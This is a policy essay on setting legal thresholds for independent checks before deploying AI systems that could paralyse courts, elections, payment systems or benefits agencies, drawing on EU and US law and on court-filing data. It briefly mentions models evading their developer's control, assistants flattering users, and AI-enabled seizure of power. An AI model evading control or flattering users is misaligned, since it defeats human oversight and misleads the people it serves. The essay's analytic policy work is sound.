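# Deployment thresholds for AI systems that could destabilise institutions

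## What a regulatory threshold is and what this one would have to do

Most AI systems, such as spam filters and translation tools, need no outside check before people use them, because their mistakes do little harm and their owners can correct them. But a few could leave an institution unable to do its work, such as a system that decides benefit claims for a whole country or one that can break into a central bank's computers. An institution here is a lasting organisation or set of rules that performs a public function, such as a court, an election, a payment system or a benefits agency. Legislators could require independent verification before such an AI system is deployed, meaning that a body the developer does not control would check the developer's safety claims.

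Legislators would then have to state in advance which systems must be checked. They cannot wait to see which ones do damage, and checking every system would overwhelm regulators and developers. Many governments have not reached this stage. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that many jurisdictions had no protocols for the development, release and deployment of the most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*.

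Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he wrote that the key to the debate was whether to go by cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks. He also asked a group of scholars to report on how the state should proceed, and their report includes a chapter on thresholds.

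### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and places whatever exceeds the value under more regulatory scrutiny than the rest. One of its examples comes from American labour law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping. The trigger quantity is revenue, the cut-off value is $500,000, and the duty is to keep records. The definition leaves a fourth part implicit, the moment of measurement, which in this example is the end of the business year. The timing hardly matters for a shop, but it matters a great deal for a check that must come before deployment, because somebody has to know the quantity early enough to carry out the check. People also disagree about when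 deployment begins, and in particular whether a developer's internal use of a system counts.

Proposals for AI often fix some of these parts and leave others vague. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body that would test "frontier" models, the most advanced of their day, up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and that passing the test could later become a condition of entering the US market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. As reported, the plan specifies a moment and a duty, but it attaches no number to "frontier-class", so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

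A single law can set several thresholds with different consequences, as a draft federal bill from the AI developer Anthropic does. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models whose annual income from AI exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. The threshold for blocking a model is much higher. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

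### Four families of trigger

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible trigger quantities into four families and pair each with a rule that already exists outside AI.

| Family | What an AI threshold could measure | Existing rule of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs |
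| Cost | Computing power spent on training | US clean-air law requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU under closer scrutiny |

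Legislators regulating AI have mostly chosen cost-based thresholds, particularly ones based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order both set compute thresholds. California's SB 53 of 2025 combines a threshold for developers with one for models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Each of these quantities is an easily measured proxy for a risk that is hard to measure, and it can overstate or understate that risk. A sharp threshold adds its own distortion, because risk rises gradually. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) accept this in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft. They point out that a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is also somewhat arbitrary compared with 66, and that governments set speed limits anyway.

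Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators choose among the families of thresholds by starting from the purpose of the law. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to spare small firms, and test results suit a law against misuse of a particular capability. For a law meant to bring closer scrutiny to efforts likely to cause "large-scale disruption to societal operation", they suggest an impact trigger. That purpose is very close to the one at issue here. Their account of systemic risk (a term that the EU's AI Act uses more narrowly) also supports an impact trigger, because it ties such risks to the widespread deployment of models and counts single points of failure among them.

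### Models and systems

The case for impact depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which AI laws do not always make. A model is the trained AI itself, and a system is the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and interface. The same model could suggest chapter titles in a novelist's app, or a ministry could connect it to claimants' files and let it stop payments. Its training compute and its score on any test of the bare model would be the same in both settings, but only the ministry's system could bring a benefits agency to a halt. Bommasani and colleagues make the point with a knife, whose safety in general is a different question from its safety on a playground.

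The law should still cover models as well as systems in use. A criminal group with a dozen members might use a capable model to attack a payment network that has never bought an AI product, and that group's system would rank near the bottom by number of users. Institutions can fail because they depend on an AI system or because somebody uses one against them, and the two dangers show up in different measurements. The EU's AI Act already covers both systems and models. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how the Act sorts systems into four tiers of risk, with areas such as employment and law enforcement in the high-risk tier, and separately places duties on general-purpose models.

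### Three practical tests

A quantity that fits the purpose may still be useless in practice, and Bommasani and colleagues apply three practical considerations to any candidate. One is when the quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it needs the figure for its own budget. Test results require a model to test, and downstream impact can be measured only after deployment. This is awkward for a check before deployment, because measures of downstream impact fit the purpose best but become available last. A developer can forecast its user numbers, but a forecast is easier to slant than a count.

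A threshold also needs a quantity that people can measure in a way others accept. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that techniques for testing capabilities were "nascent and ad hoc", and they warn that a law may stall while the parties argue over how to measure. Nobody has a standard unit for how heavily a court or a tax office depends on a piece of software.

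Finally, outsiders should be able to confirm the number. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let organisations decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Researchers found widespread "null compliance", in which an organisation files nothing and the regulator cannot tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law. An outside laboratory may be able to repeat a capability test, but confirming training compute may require access to the data centres. User numbers can be hard for even the developer to confirm, because it cannot see who runs a model released for free download.

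Arnold and Bernardo would add four considerations to the list: how closely the quantity tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a developer can tell in advance that the rule covers it, and whether the quantity stays accurate as the technology changes. They rate training compute well on evasion and clarity but worse on the other two, so they would pair it with capability tests. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using compute alone and would keep it, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches the same view for a different reason, which is that no one can judge from a compute figure whether a risk is acceptable.

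Legislation usually pays too little attention to keeping a threshold accurate over time. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that the final draft of SB 1047 provided for none apart from an inflation adjustment. SB 53 does better, because it requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), although these change nothing until the legislature acts on them. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies such a law should cover as one of the design choices still open to California.

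*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that the cut-off may have to stay below the frontier if society adapts more slowly than capabilities rise. Courts and public agencies tend to change their procedures slowly, and an older model could still overwhelm an office whose procedures predate it. The law could miss that model if each update raised the cut-off to cover only the newest few.

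### Misses and false alarms

Any threshold will produce both misses, which are dangerous systems it fails to catch, and false alarms, which are harmless systems it catches. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose that developers release 100 systems a year and that 2 of them are dangerous. A loose rule sends 20 systems to be checked and catches both dangerous ones, with 18 false alarms. A tight rule sends 5 and catches only one dangerous system, with 4 false alarms. If each check costs $5 million, the loose rule costs $100 million a year, while the tight rule costs $25 million plus any losses caused by the system it misses. The tight rule is therefore cheaper only if the expected loss from that system is below $75 million.

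An expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a dangerous system has a one-in-ten chance of doing its harm, an expected loss of $75 million corresponds to an actual harm of $750 million.

The example also makes the loose rule look better than it should, because it assumes that a check never fails and that a false alarm costs nothing beyond the check. Unreliable checks and delays to harmless products both strengthen the case for checking fewer systems. If the check recognises a dangerous system only 60 per cent of the time, spending the extra $75 million catches an average of 0.6 more dangerous systems, and the break-even loss rises to $125 million. If the check is perfect but each false alarm delays a harmless product at a cost of $2 million, the loose rule's 14 additional false alarms compared with the tight rule add $28 million and raise the break-even loss to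 $103 million.

How much harm a false alarm does depends even more on the duty that the threshold triggers. If a developer must only register with the government, a false alarm means some extra paperwork, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats the downside of such rules as practically negligible. The same paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis once a rule can prevent deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a heavier scheme, in which developers of the highest-risk models would need approval both before development and before deployment. Legislators can also limit the harm from false alarms without raising the cut-off. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter tiers of duty for some developers, outright exclusions, and lifting the duties on a model if months of use show no contribution to the risk.

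In the United States, the duties in force are mostly light. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam's *United States* (November 2026) reports that Illinois will also require an annual independent compliance audit from 2028, and that federal proposals for evaluation before deployment have not become law. California has begun to regulate who may audit AI but does not require developers to obtain an audit as a condition of doing business, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Borrowing the cut-offs in these laws for a mandatory check before deployment would be risky. Legislators chose them for duties that cost far less, and a cut-off that is sensible for a disclosure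 rule may be much too low for a check costing millions, or may cover the wrong systems.

Nobody has a figure for the loss when a threshold misses a system that harms institutions. The threshold for blocking a model in Anthropic's draft bill counts deaths, serious injuries and dollars of damage. According to Baker Botts, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. If a flawed system left a benefits agency unable to decide claims for two months, the harm would come from none of those three sources. An accountant could add up the late payments, but would struggle to put a dollar figure on what follows when claimants stop believing that the agency will answer them, or when the losing side in an election has a plausible reason to reject the count.

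Legislators who choose a rule on grounds of cost put a value on the expected loss, even if they never discuss it. In the example above, those who choose the tight rule have valued it at less than $75 million. Levy and Perl would have a public authority make that kind of judgement openly. The authority would first decide, as a matter of values, what probability of failure to accept, and engineers would then measure whether a system stays within it. Aviation regulators already work this way, but Levy and Perl find no major AI framework that quantifies acceptable risk. Their method measures how often a system makes errors in ordinary operation and leaves out deliberate attacks. A ministry could use it to learn how often its claims software will be wrong, but would still have to decide how many wrong decisions its appeals office can handle before it stops functioning.

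## What counts as destabilising an institution

A law on destabilising AI systems must define what it would mean for courts, elections, payment systems and public agencies to stop functioning. A ministry, for example, needs such a definition for its appeals office before it can decide how many wrong decisions the office can handle. Most existing definitions come from finance, where economists and regulators have long distinguished the failure of a bank from the failure of a banking system.

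### Definitions from finance

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. The sign of such a breakdown is parts failing together, such as many of a country's banks collapsing within a short time. The definition covers any cause, but it does not specify how much of the system has to fail, or for how long.

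Economists use the term "systemic risk" for three different processes. The first is a big shock, such as a sudden recession, that hurts most banks at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A fails to repay Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then fails to repay Bank C. The third is a common shock, which can spread even if the banks owe each other nothing. When one bank fails, depositors withdraw their money from banks with similar investments before they know which ones are sound.

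In *Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2008) compared several definitions of systemic risk and found that they share only a trigger event that causes a chain of bad economic consequences. His own definition is narrower. An economic shock must set off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and capital must become more expensive or harder to obtain as a result. A string of bank failures that left companies able to borrow on the same terms as before would not qualify. Schwarcz also excludes ordinary market downturns and warns against using "systemic" after the fact as a political label for any large loss.

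The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. It defines systemic risk as any risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy of the Union or a member state and the functioning of the internal market. The definition doesn't require a shock or a chain of events. The current text adds that every type of financial firm, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". That is realistic, but a threshold has to separate the important ones from the unimportant.

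Two other definitions from finance are more useful for a law about institutions. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements suggested defining systemic risk as a "disruption to the flow of financial services" with serious consequences for the real economy. This wording, quoted in *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System*, concerns the service that banks provide more than their survival. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defining Systemic Risk* (2009) includes a definition in which the system shifts to a much worse state and self-reinforcing feedback makes the shift hard to reverse. Castellano, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, defines systemic risk as the probability that an event will escalate until it impairs essential services, and applies this to disease outbreaks as well as bank failures.

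Even in finance, regulators have found these definitions hard to apply. Taylor (2010), in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, argues that any definition must include a trigger, a way for the damage to spread, and severe harm to the wider economy. He concludes that "systemic risk" is still as vague as Kaufman and Scott had found it, and far harder to measure than inflation or unemployment. He points out that no major payment, clearing or settlement system failed in the crisis that began in 2007, although some credit markets froze. Whether an observer concludes that the financial system failed could therefore depend on whether they take its function to be lending or moving payments, so a law has to name the function in advance.

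### How EU law uses the term

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets four conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it must have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

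The first condition, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, narrows the definition of systemic risk the most. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a risk that older models pose to the same extent may not count. The definition does not name courts or agencies, so a lawyer would have to argue that paralysing a court harms fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article also does not specify how long the paralysis must last.

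The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to systemic risk, according to Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last could cover some attacks on elections. None of the four covers a benefits agency that stops working because its software is unreliable, although developers must also look for risks outside the list.

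The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists risks rather than giving a general definition as the AI Act does. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines above a certain number of users must assess four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic debate, elections and public security; and effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The list is open-ended, but elections are the only public institution it names. This is understandable in a law about platforms, but it leaves out most of the institutions at issue here.

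### A broader definition and the case for the narrow one

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh think that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. They propose four criteria of their own:

- **Scale:** the harm affects large parts of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage to the whole exceeds the sum of the injuries to individuals.
- **Irreversibility:** the harm may be difficult or impossible to undo.
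- **Complexity:** connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

In one of their examples, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. This was a serious wrong to him, but it is not a systemic harm if such cases remain exceptional. In their view, false statements become a systemic harm when they are so common that people lose trust in sources of information, including the evidence used in courts.

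They also distinguish four levels at which AI can cause such harm. At the single-model level, many products depend on one model, so its errors affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, separate models with similar training data fail in the same way, as banks with similar investments do. At the model-platform level, a platform's recommendation algorithm spreads what a model produces. At the model-institution level, an organisation builds AI into its own decisions, as when police forces use predictions that repeat old biases. A check that examines one model at a time could easily miss multi-model failures, because each model might look acceptable by itself.

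They mainly criticise the AI Act for tying its definition of systemic risk to the most advanced models. They conclude that "specific" most plausibly means that the risk must be significantly higher in those models than in others. A risk that is equally high in old and new models would then fall outside the definition, however high it is. False statements fit this definition poorly, since the newest models tend to make fewer of them. A model can also lose its classification when a better one appears, even though its users and its dangers haven't changed.

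Hacker and colleagues also object to the reference to the Union market. If "market" means commerce, harm to democratic debate counts only when somebody can show a commercial effect. A small member state's constitutional court could stop working without much effect on trade. They prefer to read the market as including the rights and laws that structure it, and they recommend deleting the phrase when legislators next revise the Act.

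There is a good case for the narrower wording. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Institutions have had the least time to prepare for new capabilities, and developers can test capabilities before release, whereas damage to an institution appears only afterwards. Ordinary models still face some regulation, because the AI Act separately requires risk management for high-risk systems and the Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms. If the definition included every popular chatbot, the Commission would have to divide its staff among many more models. However, Recital 111 also gives significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, which suggests the drafters had widely used models in mind too. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless read the articles themselves as requiring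 high-impact capabilities.

The market wording is harder to defend. The EU adopted the AI Act under its power to harmonise the internal market, and referring to the market might help keep the Act within that power. But the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and no such condition.

Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit the duties to models above a certain computing power or test score, or to companies above a certain size, for instance to spare small firms. They object to putting such limits in the definition of the harm, and for a law about institutions they are right. If only the most advanced models can pose a systemic risk by definition, an older model that paralyses a court does not count as a case the threshold missed, and regulators have no reason to correct the threshold. Legislators should define the harm without mentioning the type of model, and separately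 choose the measure that triggers the duties.

### The gap in American law

American legislators have defined the harm more concretely. California's SB 53, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things:

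- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, uses the same figures and almost the same list. It adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office gives the cut-off for human harm as "50+", but a risk of exactly 50 deaths would not meet the threshold in the bill's text. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

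A discredited election would usually not meet these tests. Suppose a campaign team uses a model to produce thousands of convincing fake recordings of officials altering ballots, and half the country rejects the result. Nobody has died, and the cost of holding the election again is public spending, which is hard to describe as property damage. People directed the model throughout, so it did not act without oversight. The team also acted many times over several weeks, so a "single incident" would be hard to show. If a model broke into the counting system by itself, that would be a cyberattack of the kind the laws describe, but it would still not have caused the required deaths or billion dollars in damage. Riots after the election could cause those deaths, but lawyers would then argue over whether the model had materially contributed to them.

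A court paralysed by lawsuits would not qualify either, because filing a lawsuit is not a cyberattack or a theft. That would be true even if the losses exceeded $1 billion. Both texts count intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that a legal claim loses its value when no judge can hear it in time. The FRONTIER Act also excludes falls in share value, so one of the largest losses from a false report about a bank would not count.

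These omissions would also affect independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety measures. These organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An AI system that could disable a benefits agency without killing anyone or destroying property would have no catastrophic risk to weigh, so it could pass.

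Deaths and dollars have the advantage of being countable, so a judge applying SB 53 does not have to decide what an election is for. A definition based on institutions will never be quite that simple, but it can still rely on measurable quantities.

### A working definition in four parts

An AI system destabilises an institution if it causes the institution to lose a named public function by more than a stated amount and for longer than a stated time, and the institution cannot restore that function with its ordinary staff, budget and legal powers. The focus on function comes from the definitions based on financial services, and the recovery condition comes from Pew's definition and Hacker and colleagues' criterion of irreversibility. The definition also sets cut-offs for the size and duration of the loss, which most of the definitions above lack. The figures in the table are invented to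 show the form a rule could take.

| Institution | Function | Size of the loss | Duration | Sign that it cannot recover alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Deciding cases within the legal time limit | 30 per cent fewer cases decided on time | 3 months | It needs an emergency law or judges from elsewhere |
| Election | Settling who holds office | The result for a national office remains in dispute | Past the date for taking office | Another body must decide, or the vote must be held again |
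| Payment system | Completing payments on the day they are due | 10 per cent of payments by value fail | 1 day | The central bank must step in |
| Benefits agency | Paying eligible people on time | 20 per cent of payments are late | 1 month | It needs emergency money or another agency's staff |

The durations differ because some institutions can tolerate longer delays than others. A court can close for a public holiday without harm, while a payment system that stops for a day may leave companies unable to pay their workers. The election row would not cover every loss of trust. If many voters doubt the result but the winner takes office on time, the election has still performed its function, although survey results could be an early sign that the next one is at risk.

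### Testing the definition on hard events

Suppose that a court receives 10,000 cases a month, can decide 10,500, and is legally required to decide each within three months. AI tools then double the number of filings for six months. The court now decides 10,500 cases a month, more than before, so a count of decisions would show an improvement. But its backlog grows by 9,500 a month and reaches 57,000. If the court takes cases in order, every new case misses the limit once the backlog passes 31,500, which happens in the fourth month. When filings return to normal, the court can reduce the backlog by only 500 cases a month, so new cases keep missing the limit for another four years and three months.

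The duration in the definition therefore has to be how long the loss lasts, which can be much longer than the event that caused it. The institution's ability to recover matters just as much. If judges already have the power to reject duplicate filings in bulk, they might clear the backlog in weeks, and the surge would be a manageable nuisance.

Attribution is harder, because the filings might come from thousands of people using a dozen different models, with no developer causing the surge alone. Legislators could ask whether a system materially contributes to the loss, the standard SB 53 uses for deaths and property damage. But if ten similar tools each produce a tenth of the extra filings, each developer can blame the other nine. Hacker and colleagues describe this multi-model problem. A regulator could address it by assessing similar tools as a group.

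Some of the new filings may also come from tenants with good claims who could never afford a lawyer. The tools help these tenants, and the government's best response may be to appoint more judges. Applying the definition can show that the court has lost function, but not who should pay to restore it.

An AI system could start a run on a sound bank by inventing a story that it is insolvent. If the bank failed, the working definition would not count this as destabilising an institution as long as people could still make payments and borrow elsewhere. Kaufman and Scott's evidence suggests that the damage would often be limited to that bank. They found little sign that American depositors often run on solvent banks, or that such runs make the banks insolvent. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent to it. The government protected them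 all, but congressional staff calculated that even if those banks had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, only 27 would have become insolvent.

This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it predates mobile banking, which lets customers move deposits within minutes. Kaufman and Scott also rely on a simulation of interbank lending in 1998, in which the failure of the largest borrower brought down only two to six other banks, even at a high assumed rate of loss. Taylor notes an objection that the simulation left out how banks would react after the first round of losses. Schwarcz cites one study that attributed between a third and a half of bank failures in the Great Depression to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributed the failures to the banks' own weaknesses.

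The same dispute arises when investigators try to attribute a run to an AI system. If the bank was close to insolvency, an accurate report might have caused the same run a week later. Investigators can compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the false story, although Kaufman and Scott warn that it is often unclear before a crisis which banks are solvent. Evaluators checking a system before deployment cannot make that comparison, so they would have to judge whether the system makes a run on a reasonably sound bank much more likely.

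When an AI service answers questions about local affairs more cheaply than the town's newspaper, the newspaper may close. Alan Greenspan, quoted by Schwarcz, observed that one person's market failure may be another's "natural and healthy, even if harsh" outcome. The definition protects the function of informing the public, not the company. If the new service pays people to attend council meetings and report on them, that function survives the newspaper's closure. If it only summarises what the newspaper's reporters wrote, the function will disappear with them.

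The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose reporters attended 60 of every 100 council meetings before the service arrived, and the figure was already falling by 5 a year. Two years later they attend 20. That is 40 fewer than the original 60, but the old trend would have reduced the figure to 50, so at most 30 of the lost meetings are due to the service. Developers will favour projections that show a steep decline without their product. Regulators can limit that argument by fixing the projection method before deployment, though the forecast will still be uncertain.

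Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide claims, and each year it loses 10 per cent of the staff who could decide them by hand. If it started with 400, it would have about 191 after seven years. Comparing each year with the one before would never show a loss above 10 per cent, but comparing with the first year would show that more than half of the experts had gone. Schwarcz's definition would not cover this slow loss of expertise because there is no shock, and SB 53 would not cover it because there is no single incident.

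Yet the agency may still pay every claimant on time, so it has not lost its function. Losing an old skill, as may happen with any useful tool, matters here only if the agency would need that skill when the AI system fails. The agency can find out by switching the system off for a day and counting how many claims its staff decide. If they manage a third of the usual number, the agency is not yet destabilised under the definition, but it has lost much of its ability to recover. A fault that would once have caused a week's delay could now stop payments for months. The developer cannot measure this at the first deployment, because the loss of staff comes later and depends on the agency's decisions.

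An AI translation tool could let people in a dictatorship read banned reports about their rulers, so that the state's censors can no longer control the news. The censorship office is a lasting organisation, it would lose much of its function, and it might never recover. Taken literally, the definition would count the tool as destabilising, although many people would consider its effect a benefit.

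Legislators could count only functions that serve the public. That would exclude the censors, but the regime would reply that its censors protect public order, and democracies restrict some speech for similar reasons. Legislators could instead list the protected institutions. Voters in a democracy could challenge that list, but a dictatorship would put its censors on it. Schwarcz can treat systemic risk as an economic concept because changes in the cost of capital show the harm. Courts and censorship offices have no comparable price, so legislators have to make a political judgement about which institutions deserve protection.

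The definition of destabilising could be neutral about whether an institution is good or bad. The authorities would make that judgement after the check, since a finding that a system is destabilising need not lead to a ban. For example, examiners would report that a translation tool weakens censorship, and the authorities would allow it. This works only if the authorities are willing to approve tools that weaken bad institutions. Under a dictatorship, the developer would have to submit the tool to the government it threatens.

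## How AI could destabilise institutions and what has been observed

Writers on AI and institutions describe six main ways AI could stop an institution from doing its work. People could use it to overload courts and agencies, corrupt the information they rely on, or disrupt elections. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, could break into public-sector computers. Officials who depend on AI could lose the expertise to manage without it, and a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power.

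By late 2026 there were real cases of the first four. In nearly all of them the institution kept working, so they do not meet the working definition of destabilisation. The main exception is Romania's 2024 presidential election, and people still disagree about how much AI had to do with it.

### Seven threats to the work of government

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people vote, sue, petition and comment. In the processing stage, officials and judges use this input to make decisions. In the feedback stage, institutions publish their decisions and reasons, which people can challenge. The draft identifies seven threats to this loop and considers whether training models to behave better would reduce them.

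| Threat | Where it acts | What happens | Would better-behaved models help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Public debate | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of arguments narrows | Partly, but training for safety also causes some of the narrowing |
| Belief reinforcement | Public debate | Assistants agree with their users, whose views become harder to change | Partly, if developers train them to flatter less |
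| Congested bureaucracy | Processing | Agencies receive more plausible submissions than their staff can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Processing | Doubtful content appears faster than anyone can check it | Only a little |
| Unauditable authority | Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why an AI system made a decision | Partly, if its explanations become reliable |
| Normative centralisation | Accountability | A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about what it may do | Not by itself, because the model is working as intended |
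| Power concentration | Every stage | Governments need citizens' work and taxes less, so they have less reason to answer to them | No |

The last column matters for any check before deployment. For example, a million polite, accurate submissions could overwhelm an agency, but an evaluator who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong with the model that wrote them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven threats are already visible to some degree, but their evidence is stronger for some than for others. Much of the evidence they cite for the two threats to public debate comes from experiments on individual users, which cannot show that an institution has lost a function. None of the seven threats covers an AI agent breaking into a government computer, although this has since become one of the best-documented pathways.

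They consider the objection that institutions will adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that institutions may now have years rather than decades to do so, and that a weakened institution adapts badly. But one of their own examples supports the objection. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan, the government put the problem to 447 randomly selected citizens in 2024. A law based on the citizens' proposals made platforms liable for such advertisements, which fell by 94 per cent within a year.

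### Overloading courts and agencies

Public bodies have long relied on the effort it takes to write to them. A layperson used to need weeks of work or the money for a lawyer to bring a lawsuit, which kept the number of lawsuits near what judges and clerks could handle. A chatbot removes much of that work and expense, but the court must still deal with every lawsuit filed, so a backlog can build up.

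The best evidence comes from US federal courts. Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases and 46 million docket entries, which record each document or order in a case. Excluding prisoners' cases, people without lawyers brought around 11 per cent of these cases for about two decades. The share reached 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. Paperwork grew even faster than the number of cases. By 2025, docket entries from the first 180 days of cases brought without lawyers were 158 per cent above the average before AI.

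AI is the most likely cause of the rise. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, but 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The rise is concentrated in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where complaints rely heavily on standard documents, and does not appear in patent or securities law, which needs specialists. It also appears in 44 of the 50 states at once, so a local cause is unlikely. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* notes that the exact size of AI's contribution remains hard to establish.

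The courts have kept functioning so far. Shah and Levy found that cases take about as long as before and end in much the same ways. Shah predicts that courts unable to manage the surge "will basically have to grind to a halt" (Futurism, *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*). A problem may take time to show up in the average length of a case, because researchers learn how long a case took only when it ends.

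In the federal district of Vermont, cases from people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the additional cases asked the court to order the US immigration service to decide long-delayed applications for residence or citizenship. Online guides recommended drafting the petitions with Microsoft Copilot, a free AI assistant, and filing them in Vermont because the court there was fast. If the petitions succeeded, they may have helped the immigration service do its job while making the court's job harder.

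Judges have some defences against AI-assisted filings. After a man in Minnesota used ChatGPT and Claude to help produce a complaint and 50 further filings, Judge Patrick Schiltz ordered staff to shred anything else he sent. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts cannot give irrelevant AI filings an unlimited audience (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Stricter rules can keep a court running, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect them to burden people with few resources the most. Using AI to sort the filings would create a new risk, because its errors would affect who gets a hearing.

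Public consultations are easier to flood than courts, since filing a comment is usually free. In June 2025 the agency that regulates air pollution in Southern California considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Government Technology reports that, according to public records, more than 20,000 opposing comments came from CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* that environmental and health groups have since asked officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake.

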